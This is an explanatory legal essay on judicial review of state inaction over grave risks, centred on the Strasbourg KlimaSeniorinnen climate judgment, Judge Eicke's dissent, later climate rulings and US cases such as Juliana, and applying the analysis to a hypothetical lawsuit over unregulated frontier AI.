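# Should Courts Police State Inaction on Technological Risk? Separation-of-Powers Objections, from Climate Change to AI

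## State inaction, judicial review and the KlimaSeniorinnen case

Judicial review is the power of courts to examine whether public authorities have kept within the law. Usually, someone harmed by an authority's decision, such as granting a permit or passing a statute, asks a judge to strike it down. Claimants in Europe have also argued, especially over climate change, that a government has breached their rights by doing too little about a grave risk. State inaction, in this sense, is a government's failure to adopt or enforce measures against a risk, which someone challenges as a breach of legal duty. Judges and scholars disagree about whether courts should decide such claims at all, and most of their arguments also apply, to varying degrees, to advanced artificial intelligence.

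A judge has more to decide in a claim about inaction than in a challenge to an act. If a neighbour challenges a power station's operating permit and the permit is unlawful, the judge annuls it and the station stops. If the neighbour instead complains that the government has no rules on emissions from power stations, there is nothing to annul. The judge has to find a legal duty to make rules, decide how much rule-making would have been enough, and ask whether the missing rules would have made any difference to the person suing. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the leading European judgment on inaction over climate change, the European Court of Human Rights noted that most of its earlier environmental cases on access to a court had been about permits for particular facilities. Climate change, by contrast, has no single source, and no one country's emissions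 cause the harm alone.

That court sits in Strasbourg, and lawyers often call it the Strasbourg Court. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), a treaty among the member states of the Council of Europe. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the court's case law.

The separation of powers divides public authority among the legislature, the executive and the courts. Parliament sets a speed limit, the police enforce it, and a judge decides whether a particular driver broke it. A judge who thinks the limit is too high has no power to lower it. Justiciability is the narrower question of whether a court can and may decide an issue by legal standards. In *Athanassoglou and Others*, an earlier case, the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the applicants were really contesting the use of nuclear energy itself, and it left that choice to each state's democratic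 process.

A positive obligation requires the state to take steps to protect a right, not only to refrain from violating it. If a private company runs a dangerous chemical works, for example, the state must license and supervise the works and make the operator take measures to protect the neighbours. Every human-rights claim about inaction depends on a positive obligation.

The margin of appreciation is the room for choice that the Strasbourg Court leaves to national authorities. If a river threatens a town, for example, one government may build dykes and another may move the residents, and either choice may satisfy the Convention. Subsidiarity is the principle that national authorities are the first to protect Convention rights and the Court only reviews how they do so. The Court applied this principle in *Duarte Agostinho*, a climate case that six young people from Portugal brought against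 Portugal and 32 other states. It dismissed their complaint against Portugal because they had not first gone to the Portuguese courts (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025, *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*).

### Hearing, reviewing and ordering

The debate often conflates whether a court may hear the case, how closely it may examine what the government has done, and what it may order.

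Judicial review of state inaction raises three issues. The first is whether the case is justiciable and who has standing to sue. The second is the intensity of review, which ranges from a check for obvious failure to a judgment on the merits of the policy. The third is the remedy. A court can declare only that the state has broken the law, order the government to act, or even specify the figure that the government must reach.

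A court may hear a case but defer to the government on nearly everything, or it may examine a policy in detail, find it unlawful, and issue only a declaration. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia Law School, which intervened in KlimaSeniorinnen, told the European Court of Human Rights that courts elsewhere had dealt with the separation of powers in climate cases in three ways. Some gave governments only limited deference where inaction threatened human rights. Some reviewed the legality of the government's actions but left it wide discretion over the ultimate climate target. Others held that they could not dictate a standard or a remedy, though they might still grant a declaration. A court can take any of these positions and still hear the case.

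The distinction matters because an objection can be stronger against one answer than another. Judges are badly placed to write an energy policy, which is a good reason for a court not to order one, but a poor reason for it to refuse to say whether a government has missed a deadline in its own statute.

### KlimaSeniorinnen in outline

The association Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (roughly, Senior Women for Climate Protection Switzerland) has more than 2,000 members, with an average age of 73. Four women joined its case. One of them, who had a pacemaker, had collapsed in a doctor's waiting room on a hot day in August 2015. She died while the case was before the Strasbourg Court. The applicants based their legal argument on evidence that heatwaves kill and that older women are among those at greatest risk.

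In November 2016, the applicants asked the Swiss government and three federal bodies to end what they called unlawful omissions. They wanted domestic emissions cut to at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020 and at least 50% below by 2030. They also wanted the authorities to carry out measures that Swiss law already required. As a fallback, they asked for a declaration that the omissions were unlawful.

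No Swiss authority or court ruled on whether the country's climate policy was adequate. The federal environment department rejected the applicants' request in 2017 because, it said, they were seeking general rules and could use their political rights to pursue them. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed their appeal in 2018, finding that climate change did not affect older women differently from the general public. The Federal Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal in 2020. It reasoned that warming would not exceed the Paris Agreement's limit of "well below 2°C" in the near future, so the state's omissions did not yet affect the applicants' rights with enough intensity. It classed the action as an *actio popularis*, a suit brought in the general interest by someone without a personal stake, and said that political means suited its aim better than legal ones.

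The case then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where a Grand Chamber of 17 judges gave judgment on 9 April 2024. The Court began its assessment with the separation of powers. It accepted that measures against climate change depend on democratic decision-making and that judicial intervention "cannot replace or provide any substitute for" action by legislatures and executives. But it added that democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority in disregard of the rule of law, and it described the work of courts as complementary to the democratic process.

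The judges applied different standing tests to the individual applicants and the association. An individual must show a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection. This threshold is especially high, and none of the four women met it. An association may sue without showing that any of its members would meet it. It must be lawfully established in the country or have standing to act there, pursue the dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and be genuinely qualified and representative to act for them. KlimaSeniorinnen met these conditions, so the case proceeded on the association's claims alone.

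The central holding concerns Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private and family life. From that article the Court derived a right to effective protection by the state from serious adverse effects of climate change on life, health, well-being and quality of life. The state's primary duty is to adopt, and to apply in practice, measures capable of mitigating those effects, with a view to reaching net neutrality (no more greenhouse gas emitted than removed) within roughly three decades. In judging whether a state has done enough, the Court looks at whether its authorities have had due regard to the need to:

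1. set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions still allowed until then, through a carbon budget (the total emissions still allowed if warming is to stay under a given limit) or an equivalent method;
2. set intermediate targets and pathways that can in principle meet the national goals;
3. provide evidence that the country is meeting its targets or is on the way to meeting them;
4. keep the targets up to date with due diligence, on the best available evidence;
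5. act in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent manner.

The Court makes an overall assessment, so a shortcoming on one point does not necessarily put the state in breach. It also expects states to take adaptation measures against the most severe or imminent effects, give the public access to the relevant information, and have a procedure for considering the views of affected people in the decision.

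The Court reviews a state's climate aims more closely than the means it chooses to achieve them. In § 543 of the judgment, it gave states a reduced margin of appreciation over whether to commit to combating climate change and what aims to set, but a wide margin over the means. It justified the reduced margin by the gravity of the threat, the general consensus on what is at stake, and the states' own commitments to carbon neutrality. A government may therefore choose between a fuel tax and a building code, for example, but it has much less freedom to set a target that cuts emissions slowly, or to set no target at all.

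Switzerland fell short mainly in the aims it set. Its statute required a 20% cut in emissions by 2020, although the government's own 2009 assessment had found that industrialised countries needed to cut theirs by 25 to 40%. Emissions from 2013 to 2020 averaged only about 11% below the 1990 level. Voters rejected a stronger law in a June 2021 referendum. Parliament then amended the old one to add a target through 2024, and a newer Climate Act set intermediate targets only from 2031, leaving 2025 to 2030 unregulated. The Swiss government argued that voters had objected to the proposed means, not to climate protection itself. The Court replied that states have a wide choice of means, but that there was still a legislative gap after the vote, regardless of how a country organises its law-making.

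Switzerland had no carbon budget. Its government argued that there was no established method for calculating a national one. The European Court of Human Rights was not convinced that a framework could be effective without some quantified limit, and it noted that the German Federal Constitutional Court had rejected an argument similar to Switzerland's. It found a violation of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one. The dissenter, Judge Tim Eicke, thought the majority had gone far beyond the permissible limits of interpretation.

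The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 6, which guarantees access to a court in disputes over civil rights, though Eicke reasoned differently. The holding is narrower than its reputation because the Court applied Article 6 to only part of the Swiss action. Most of the action demanded new legislation, and Article 6 gives nobody a right to go to court to compel a parliament to legislate. The rest complained that the authorities were not carrying out existing law, and the Court held that this part deserved a hearing. It accepted that separating the legislature from the judiciary is a legitimate reason to limit access to the courts. But it found the limit disproportionate because the Swiss courts had never examined the association's standing and had concluded that there was still time to act without sufficiently examining the scientific evidence.

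The Court was most restrained on the remedy. The association claimed no damages and received 80,000 euros for its costs. The applicants had asked the Court to indicate that Switzerland must take suitable steps towards a 40% emissions cut by 2030 and carbon neutrality by 2050, without prescribing particular measures. The Swiss government objected that any specific indication would violate subsidiarity and the separation of powers. In § 657 the Court declined to be "detailed or prescriptive", given the complexity of the issues. It left the choice of measures to Switzerland, subject to supervision by the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that monitors compliance with Strasbourg judgments. That supervision is still open. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the Committee found implementation insufficient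 and asked Switzerland for another report in 2026.

### A hypothetical claim about frontier AI

The objections to judicial involvement are easier to test against a specific case. Suppose an association goes to court in a Council of Europe state, seeking only a declaration that the state breaches the right to life by leaving frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) without binding safety rules. The association alleges that such systems could help a person with little training make a biological weapon, that criminals could use them to disable hospitals or power grids, and that a developer could lose control of a system, causing deaths.

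The claim resembles KlimaSeniorinnen in form, but the precedent helps it less than the resemblance suggests. Article 6 applied only to the part of the Swiss action alleging that the authorities had failed to carry out existing law. The association cannot allege this, because its complaint is that binding rules do not exist. Whether a national court must hear the claim would depend largely on national law; Article 6 may apply, for example, where individuals can challenge legislation directly before a constitutional court. The answer would not settle the outcome in Strasbourg, where the court reviewed the gaps in Swiss legislation under Article 8 even though Article 6 gave no right to have a national court fill them.

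Standing is also uncertain. The Court based its generous standing rule for associations on the special features of climate change, and Wewerinke-Singh reports that in January 2025 the Court declined to extend the rule to a case about toxic waste.

The climate judgment left open whether Article 2, the right to life, applied to the association's complaint, calling this "more questionable" than the application of Article 8. Article 2 requires a "real and imminent" risk to life. In the climate context, the European Court of Human Rights said, this may mean a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat, with some closeness in substance and time to the harm alleged. The Swiss association could cite studies attributing tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000 to heatwaves. An association suing over frontier AI would rest its case mainly on deaths that it fears. It could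 also plead Article 8, as the Swiss applicants did, and a careful lawyer probably would. Article 2 is the harder test, but it is more useful here because the gravest warnings about AI concern loss of life.

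## Judge Eicke's dissent and the later case law

Tim Eicke, then the United Kingdom's judge on the European Court of Human Rights, explained his lone dissenting vote on Article 8 in a 70-paragraph opinion annexed to the judgment. In §§ 5–7 he wrote that he completely shared his colleagues' view of the urgency of climate change, that every tenth of a degree of warming does further damage, and that many of the necessary steps were already overdue. He said his principal disagreement was solely about the role the Court could play.

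Eicke also joined the unanimous finding that Switzerland had violated Article 6, but he based it on the four women's complaint, not the association's. The Swiss courts had accepted that the women had an interest worthy of protection, and the Swiss government did not contest that they could complain under this article (§§ 22–26). Eicke compared their position with *Balmer-Schafroth* and *Athanassoglou*, two older cases in which opponents of Swiss nuclear power stations had sought a hearing. Those applicants lost because they could not show a direct enough link between the plants and a danger to themselves. Eicke thought the majority had already found such a link in the climate case when it accepted that the association's claim bore directly on its members' health (§ 57). Even on his view, a Swiss court should have examined whether the authorities were carrying out the existing climate law,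 including their acknowledged failure to meet the 2020 target.

### Can the Convention reach climate harm?

The Strasbourg Court treats the Convention as a "living instrument" and reads it in light of present conditions, not those of 1950, when states first signed it. Lawyers call this evolutive interpretation. Eicke accepted the method but argued that his colleagues had exceeded its limits (§§ 16–19). He wrote that the Court may take other treaties into account but can enforce only the Convention. He added that the Court cannot read into the Convention a right that it did not originally contain, especially one that states deliberately left out. He took this second limit from *Johnston and Others v. Ireland* (1986), in which the Court declined to find a right to divorce in the Convention.

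Eicke thought that states had also deliberately left environmental protection out of the Convention as it stands today, though he conceded that the original drafters may never have considered it. Since 1999 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, has repeatedly asked governments to add a right to a healthy environment by protocol, a treaty that supplements the Convention. By April 2024 governments had accepted none of its proposals. Eicke concluded that the new right to protection from climate harm, and the duty to cut emissions that came with it, had no basis in Article 8 (§ 65).

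The majority granted much of this. It repeated that no article of the Convention provides general protection of the environment as such (§ 445), and it declined to decide whether states now have a legal obligation to recognise a right to a healthy environment (§ 448). It relied on the narrower point that an environmental problem comes within Article 8 when it harms a person, as distinct from causing a general decline in the environment (§ 446). A family whose children fall ill from a smelter's fumes can therefore complain under Article 8, but a walker who regrets the loss of a marsh cannot. The Court had long applied the article to such harm, including serious risks that had not yet materialised and cases where the state had failed to regulate private industry (§ 435). The majority reasoned that climate change also harms people, though through a longer chain of causes.

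The majority's argument is stronger on this point. The rejection of the protocol does not show that Articles 2 and 8 exclude climate harm. A free-standing right to a healthy environment would have gone further than either article, so a government could reject it without narrowing them. A parliament that votes down a general right to housing does not repeal tenants' protection against eviction. While governments were rejecting these proposals, the Court continued to find violations of Article 8 in pollution cases. Governments amended the Convention in that period through Protocol No. 15, which added subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation to its preamble, but they did not take pollution out of Article 8. *Johnston* is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because the drafters knew about divorce in 1950 and chose not to mention it, whereas a later refusal to add a new right is poor evidence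 of what the existing articles mean.

The history of the protocol is a stronger objection to what the majority did next. The majority let the association sue although no individual applicant had qualified as a victim, and Eicke thought this amounted to the *actio popularis* that the Convention excludes (§ 45). The majority's answer depends on a connection with a harmful effect on a particular person, and that connection has become weak by the time the judgment reaches the duty to move towards net neutrality. The duty begins to resemble one that a protocol on the environment might have created.

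One of Eicke's supporting arguments is weak. Under the Court's case law, Article 8 does not cover harm that is negligible compared with the hazards "inherent to life in every modern city", and he suggested that the effects of climate change have become such hazards (§§ 63–64). But this treats a test of how serious a harm is as a test of how widespread it is, so a danger would fall outside Article 8 once it affected everybody.

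The best-known academic reply, by Gerd Winter, also has a gap. Winter, a professor of public law who acted as counsel for third parties in the climate cases, defends the majority through the principle of effectiveness, which requires rights to be practical and not illusory. In *Climate Protection before the European Court of Human Rights*, Winter (2024) accepts that new facts cannot by themselves justify a new legal rule, but argues that judges may adjust an older reading that new circumstances have made useless. Eicke relied on the same principle (§ 39), so it cannot settle the dispute. It helps a judge who already believes that the right covers climate harm, but that is what Eicke and the majority disagree about.

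Eicke made a better argument almost in passing. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound some states to specific emission cuts, whereas the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each state determine its own contribution, a change he thought deliberate (§ 14). Yet the majority relied on states' climate commitments when it narrowed their margin of appreciation over aims, so governments that had avoided binding cuts in one treaty now answer for their targets under another. The majority replied that the Paris goals cannot be the sole test of compliance and that each state defines its own path to neutrality (§ 547), but every state must still reach neutrality. In Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026), Darian Pavli, one of the sixteen judges in the majority, accepts that the duty to reach net zero by about mid-century comes close to an obligation of outcome and arguably goes further than the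 duties of diligence that other international courts have described. He adds that the judgment's words "in principle" may give less developed states more time.

Most of the interpretation objection does not apply to the hypothetical association that sues over frontier AI. The right to life is in the text of Article 2, and the Court already reads that article as requiring a legislative and administrative framework that deters threats to life, a duty Eicke himself cited (§ 61). A judge could apply this duty to an AI-assisted biological attack without claiming that "life" had acquired a new meaning, and would not have to explain away a rejected environmental protocol. The objection would return only if judges specified what the rules must contain, such as which tests a developer must run before release, because Article 2 does not provide that detail.

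A dissenter in the AI case would probably turn instead to Eicke's remarks about imminence. Eicke complained that the majority had moved too easily from activities that put a life at "real and imminent risk" to activities merely capable of doing so (§§ 59–60). He also recalled a 1995 decision on French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The applicants had produced a series of scientific reports, but the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications, held that they had not shown a sufficient probability of harm to themselves (§ 36). An association that fears a loss of control over future AI systems would have to explain why its evidence is stronger.

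### Elected bodies and judges

Eicke and the majority start from the same passage on the priority of elected bodies. In *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about night flights at Heathrow, the Court said that national authorities have direct democratic legitimation and that the domestic policy-maker's role deserves special weight where opinions in a democracy may reasonably differ widely. Eicke quoted this in § 20 and the majority drew on it in § 449.

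Eicke concluded that courts should take a subsidiary role whenever policy requires weighing many interests, including those of people not before the court. The Convention sets minimum standards, and states can legislate for more if they want to. He warned his colleagues against appearing to hold the result of a Swiss referendum against Switzerland (§ 21). He also thought the reduced margin over climate aims broke with the deference the Court had shown on aircraft noise, arguably a much simpler subject (§ 66).

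The majority answered that a policy which affects someone's Convention rights is no longer merely a matter of politics. The Court can then review it, though it owes the policy-maker "substantial deference" (§ 450). This reasoning would justify review of almost any policy, but the majority also gave a more specific reason for reviewing this one. Future generations will bear an increasing share of the burden of climate change and have no part in today's decisions. Short-term interests may therefore prevail over the need for sustainable policy, and in the majority's view this risk adds to the justification for judicial review (§ 420). The argument depends on a predictable bias in how ministers and voters choose, not on judges knowing more about energy than ministers do.

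The weak point in the argument from future generations is that the unborn have no rights under the Convention. The majority said in the same paragraph that a state's obligations extend to people who are alive now, and Eicke wrote in § 42 that he saw no basis for an enforceable duty towards individuals who, by definition, are not before the Court. The argument can rest partly on children, who are alive now, also have no vote and will live with the results. Even so, the argument explains why someone should check the legislature better than it explains why the Convention lets this Court do it.

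Winter adds that courts draw their own legitimacy from independent inquiry into evidence and from reasoned argument. He also calls Eicke one-sided for listing the drawbacks of the majority's innovations without weighing them against the emergency that Eicke himself accepts. This criticism treats the question as one of balance, but Eicke's main claim is about the Court's authority, and if the Court has none, the urgency of the problem does not supply it. The weighing Winter asks for therefore makes sense only to someone who thinks that Article 8 already covers climate harm.

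Part of Eicke's objection applies only to international courts. He treated subsidiarity as an inexact counterpart of the separation of powers inside a state (§ 20). A national judge is not remote from the country in the way Strasbourg is, and the majority noted that domestic law may allow national courts a considerably wider review than the Convention allows the Strasbourg Court (§ 412). If the AI association sued in its own country's constitutional court, the government could rely only on the part of the dissent that applies to judges in general.

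### The 297-page report

Eicke illustrated the Court's technical limits with a planned United Nations review of Switzerland's latest climate report, which runs to 297 densely typed pages. The team for another Swiss submission had 21 experts from different countries, covering six areas including energy, agriculture and waste (§ 12). He wrote that neither the Court nor the Committee of Ministers has the capacity for anything approaching such a review (§ 13). He thought the Court ill-equipped to judge, for instance, whether a state keeps its targets up to date based on the best available evidence, one of the majority's own criteria (§ 67).

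The majority did not claim this capacity. It called climate change "a polycentric issue" that only coordinated changes across many sectors can address (§ 419), and it relied on others for the science. Neither Switzerland nor the intervening governments had challenged the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research (§ 432). When the parties disagreed about studies that criticised Swiss policy, the majority found that it could decide the case without resolving the dispute (§ 557). Winter notes that the Court took a similar approach to the carbon budget. It could have taken evidence on the association's own estimate, but instead it put the burden on Switzerland, which had made no calculation.

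Eicke's example therefore describes a task that the Court did not perform. Judges do not need 21 experts to see that a statute contains no target for 2025 to 2030. They would need much more help if a state had set targets for every period and the applicants argued that those targets were too weak. *Engels and Others v. Germany* might have been such a case, because the applicants argued that the German climate act was still insufficient after the amendments that followed the Federal Constitutional Court's 2021 ruling. Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR’s Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) reports that the Court dismissed the application because the applicants had not shown that they were victims, so it never examined the figures. Pavli lists each country's fair share of the remaining carbon budget among the questions that have yet to reach Strasbourg, so Eicke's doubt about technical competence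 remains untested in the kind of case where it is strongest.

### Delay, distraction and false hope

Eicke also expected litigation to slow climate policy. By the time a case reaches Strasbourg, the challenged law may have changed (§ 15). The Swiss case took more than seven years from first request to judgment, and in that time Swiss voters approved a new Climate Act. Officials would have to defend existing measures when they could be drafting new ones or negotiating with other countries. Campaigners might place false hope in the courts (§ 69). He thought the rule of law could also suffer if a state failed to carry out a judgment.

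The majority addressed the problem of outdated law by examining Swiss legislation as it stood on 14 February 2024, the day it adopted the judgment (§ 556). It offered no forecast in response to the wider charge. It did observe that past state action had been inadequate worldwide and that this increased the threat to human rights (§ 413), which suggests that it did not think the political process moved quickly when left undisturbed.

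Winter treats Eicke's prediction as a factual claim and says the record disproves it. The Dutch and German legislatures implemented the *Urgenda* and *Neubauer* rulings, in which national courts had found those countries' climate policies inadequate, and Winter sees no evidence that pending litigation has halted policy anywhere. He also thinks Eicke contradicts himself by complaining both that the Court interferes with democratic powers and that it has no effect. This second argument is too quick, because a ruling can occupy a ministry's lawyers and anger a parliament without reducing emissions, and Eicke feared something of this sort. The Dutch and German examples are more persuasive, at least for national courts. They are weaker evidence about Strasbourg, which gave Switzerland neither a figure nor a deadline. Eicke himself complained that such a general ruling would not help the governments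 that had to supervise it (§ 69).

### The judgment Eicke would have given

In § 68 Eicke described a narrower ruling. The Court "would already have achieved much", he wrote, if it had concentrated on the Article 6 violation and, "at a push", a procedural violation of Article 8. The procedural violation would have concerned access to a court and to the information people need to take part in making climate policy and to see that the authorities enforce it. The Court could have waited for a directly affected applicant, or a request for an advisory opinion, before deciding whether Switzerland was cutting emissions fast enough (§ 43).

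This is a real alternative that would have given the Swiss women a hearing on the enforcement of existing law. But Article 6 would not have covered the missing targets for 2025 to 2030, because only new legislation could set them.

The AI association would gain little from the Article 6 part of Eicke's opinion, because it has no existing rules to enforce. The procedural part is more useful. The Court has long held that a state must give people access to essential information that enables them to assess risks to their health and lives (§ 538). Suppose a government's testers found that an AI model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and the government withheld the result. A claim to that information would fall within the kind of review Eicke accepted, although the government would doubtless invoke national security.

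### Strasbourg's climate rulings after April 2024

Eicke predicted that governments would be "tied up in litigation" (§ 69), and the Court's later decisions allow a first check of that prediction. The Court gave five climate rulings in 2025, mostly from a backlog that built up while the Grand Chamber cases were pending. It declared four applications inadmissible and found no violation in the fifth.

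Individual applicants have fared worst. By February 2026, according to Columbia Law School, no individual in any climate case had met the threshold that the Grand Chamber set for the Swiss women. In *Uricchio*, a case against Italy and 31 other states, the applicant complained of allergies, breathing problems and nightmares about flooding, but supplied no medical certificate. The applicant in *De Conto*, a case against Italy and 32 other states, described severe anxiety after a storm and supplied three certificates, but the Court found that they did not establish the necessary link between her condition and her complaint. In both cases it also refused to let applicants sue countries other than their own over emissions. The applicants in *Engels* failed because none had a critical condition that public adaptation measures, or reasonable precautions of their own, could not relieve. The Court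 reasoned similarly about the individuals in a Norwegian case, and critics have objected that this reasoning moves the burden of adaptation from the state to the person at risk.

*Peter Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025) shows how the European Court of Human Rights treats a demand for one particular policy. In May 2021 three people and an environmental association asked Austria's economics minister to ban the sale of fossil fuels from fixed dates, such as 2025 for solid fuels and 2040 for aviation fuel, or to take equally effective measures. They relied on a section of the Trade Act about dangers from goods. The minister replied that trade law gave her no power to impose an energy transition, and the Austrian courts agreed. The Court's notice *Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria* (2025) explains that the three individuals' complaints failed in Strasbourg for lack of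 evidence that climate change had affected them personally. On the substance, the Court held that Article 8 guarantees no "right to a particular mitigation measure by a specific State body". The state had a wide margin in choosing its means, including whether to ban sales, especially since the minister had no power to order a ban. The Court also doubted that the right to property applies to climate harm, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*.

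Commentators have not read *Fliegenschnee* as a change of course. ECHR Blog's *Learning from Inadmissibility* (2025), which counts eight earlier climate applications that were declared inadmissible, concludes that the decision rules out fossil fuel bans based on human rights. Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* finds that the Court neither demanded more than before nor went back on *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Both readings are hard to reconcile with Eicke's picture of a court drawn ever further into climate policy. They also matter for the AI association, because a claim that the state has no framework for frontier AI would survive *Fliegenschnee* much more easily than a claim that a named ministry must ban a named kind of model.

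*Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, decided in October 2025, was the only one of the five cases to reach a judgment on the merits. Norway had issued ten petroleum production licences for the Barents Sea in 2016, and the applicants said it had not properly assessed the effects on the climate. The Court confined itself to procedure. It held that a state must carry out a timely and comprehensive assessment, in good faith and on the best available science, before it authorises a potentially dangerous activity that could adversely affect Article 8 rights (§ 318). For an oil or gas project, the assessment must include emissions from burning the fuel, even abroad. The state must also consider whether the project fits its climate obligations, and consult the public while all options are still open (§ 319). Norway won because its law provided for a further approval stage, at which the authorities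 could still meet these requirements.

This judgment is closer to § 68 of the dissent than to what Eicke feared, although it imposes a more demanding procedural duty than he had in mind. The court avoided deciding whether a state must limit oil production at all. The general wording of § 318 could in principle cover other dangerous technologies, but the duty arises when a state authorises something. Where AI developers need no permit, as in the hypothetical claim, the state has authorised nothing that a court could examine.

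The individual refusals only partly answer Eicke, because he worried mainly about associations. Pavli writes that *Greenpeace Nordic* confirmed that associations can sue, and he defends allowing this by comparing it to class actions in consumer and competition law. Eicke had also warned that where national law gives associations no standing, Strasbourg would have to act as a court of first instance, which it is ill-equipped to do (§ 50). Pavli concedes this risk and urges national systems to adopt the Strasbourg rule for associations, so that their own courts hear the evidence first. Because Pavli joined the judgment he is defending, this concession deserves more weight than his defence.

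The number of cases is the hardest part of the prediction to check. Strasbourg Observers (2026) notes that the *Fliegenschnee* applicants filed before KlimaSeniorinnen and had no opportunity to argue their case in light of it. Of the four climate cases that Columbia Law School listed as pending in February 2026, only *Friends of the Earth and Others v. the United Kingdom* dates from after the judgment. This does not suggest a large increase, but applicants must normally go through their national courts first, which can take years, so an increase would appear in those courts well before it reached Strasbourg.

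Two of the pending cases may also show whether any individual can meet the threshold. One applicant in the British case lost his home to coastal erosion, and another, who has several disabilities, lives in a care home that overheats. The applicant in *Müllner v. Austria*, which the Court has given priority, has a form of multiple sclerosis that makes it harder for him to move as the temperature rises.

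## How courts have limited their own role in cases about dangerous technology

The victim threshold that has stopped individual climate applicants in Strasbourg is one of many rules judges use to limit their role in disputes about risk. Some end a case before anyone examines the danger. Others let it proceed but leave the judge only a narrow question, such as whether the government has done anything at all. Courts developed most of these rules before the climate cases, in disputes over electoral districts, airport noise, nuclear reactors, phone masts and a particle collider. The rules differ a good deal between countries, so a claim that an American federal judge would dismiss at once may get much further in Germany.

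### Political questions in the United States

American federal courts refuse to decide "political questions", meaning issues that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. The Supreme Court gave the doctrine its modern form in *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, although many people had moved to the cities, and urban voters complained that their votes now counted for less. Justice William Brennan, who wrote the Court's opinion, listed the features that mark a political question. Open Casebook, an online collection of teaching texts, reprints the passage. In plainer words, a court should stay out if:

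1. the text of the Constitution assigns the issue to another branch of government;
2. judges have no legal standard that they could find and apply;
3. a judge could not decide without first making a policy choice that is not for courts to make;
4. a ruling would show a lack of respect for another branch;
5. there is an unusual need to stand by a political decision already taken;
6. several branches might embarrass the country by giving different answers to one question.

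Any one of these is enough, but the Tennessee case had none. UMKC's *Constitutional Limitations on the Judicial Power*, a law-school guide, explains that the Court did not think the doctrine applied merely because the case was about politics or because it was unclear what relief a judge could grant. The voters relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which a judge could apply by comparing the number of people in each district.

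In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a challenge to partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party. The Court did not deny that an extreme case could violate the Constitution, but it found no standard precise enough for judges to decide how much partisanship was too much. Both cases were about electoral maps, and the main difference was whether the judges had something to measure. A claim that an agency has missed a statutory deadline therefore resembles *Baker*, while a claim that the government tolerates too much risk from a technology is closer to *Rucho*, unless a legal text sets a limit.

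### Juliana and the power to give a remedy

A separate limit on the courts' role stopped the best-known American climate case, *Juliana v. United States* (2020), in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Twenty-one young people, an environmental organisation and a representative of future generations claimed that the federal government had violated their constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life". They asked the court to declare this and to order the government to draw up a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air.

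To sue in a federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete and personal injury, a causal link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a favourable decision would redress it. The young plaintiffs had a strong case on the first two requirements. One had left her home because of water scarcity, which separated her from relatives on the Navajo Reservation, and another had evacuated his coastal home several times because of floods. The government objected that climate change affects everyone, but the judges answered that the number of victims does not matter if each injury is concrete and personal. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court had taken the opposite approach to the older women.

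On causation, the *Juliana* plaintiffs had evidence that the federal government had actively supported fossil fuel extraction. It had authorised leases for 107 coal tracts and 95,000 oil and gas wells, and about a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters. In an earlier case, *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon*, the Ninth Circuit had refused standing to plaintiffs who blamed local agencies for failing to regulate five oil refineries, because the refineries' effect on the climate was too small to discern. The *Juliana* plaintiffs instead blamed fifty years of federal policy in a country that then produced about 15% of the world's emissions. All three judges thought the evidence of causation was enough to go to trial.

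Two of the three judges nevertheless dismissed the case because no court could redress the injuries. To meet that requirement, the relief must be substantially likely to reduce the plaintiff's injury and must be within the court's power. Judge Andrew Hurwitz, writing for the majority, reasoned that a declaration might comfort the plaintiffs but would not by itself reduce emissions. An order to stop the leases and subsidies would not be enough either, since the plaintiffs' own experts said that only transforming the whole energy system would be enough. A plan for that transformation might help, but it would involve decisions, such as how much to spend on public transport, that the majority held belong to elected officials.

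The plaintiffs reasonably answered that the judge would only have to order a plan, and the government could choose what to put in it. Hurwitz accepted that courts sometimes do this, citing *Brown v. Plata* (2011), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order to reduce overcrowding in California's prisons and left the details to the state. But a judge who orders a plan must later decide whether it is good enough, and in this case would have to supervise it for decades. The prison order capped the population at a percentage of the prisons' design capacity, so the judges could see whether California had complied. The climate plaintiffs' experts also proposed a target, 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but no order to a single government could ensure that the target was met.

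The majority's reasoning leaves plaintiffs very little to ask for, because it treated any relief strong enough to count as redress as too large for a court to grant. Hurwitz said in a footnote that he was not treating the case as a political question, although he conceded that the political question doctrine often overlaps with redressability. He also relied heavily on *Rucho*, a political question case, so the distinction may have made little practical difference to the plaintiffs.

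In *Redressability of Climate Change Injuries after Juliana*, Lifson, Bustos and Brunstein (2020) argue that the *Juliana* majority's suggestion that partial relief is not enough was dictum, a remark that did not decide the case. The majority had only expressed scepticism on the point and rested its decision on the court's lack of power. They also argue that the suggestion is inconsistent with *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal refusal to regulate greenhouse gases even though regulation would only slow the growth of emissions. The majority had distinguished that case because Massachusetts was a sovereign state asserting a procedural right. Lifson and colleagues are right about the basis for the majority's decision on the comprehensive plan, but their argument could not have secured the plan, because the court would still have lacked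 the power to order it.

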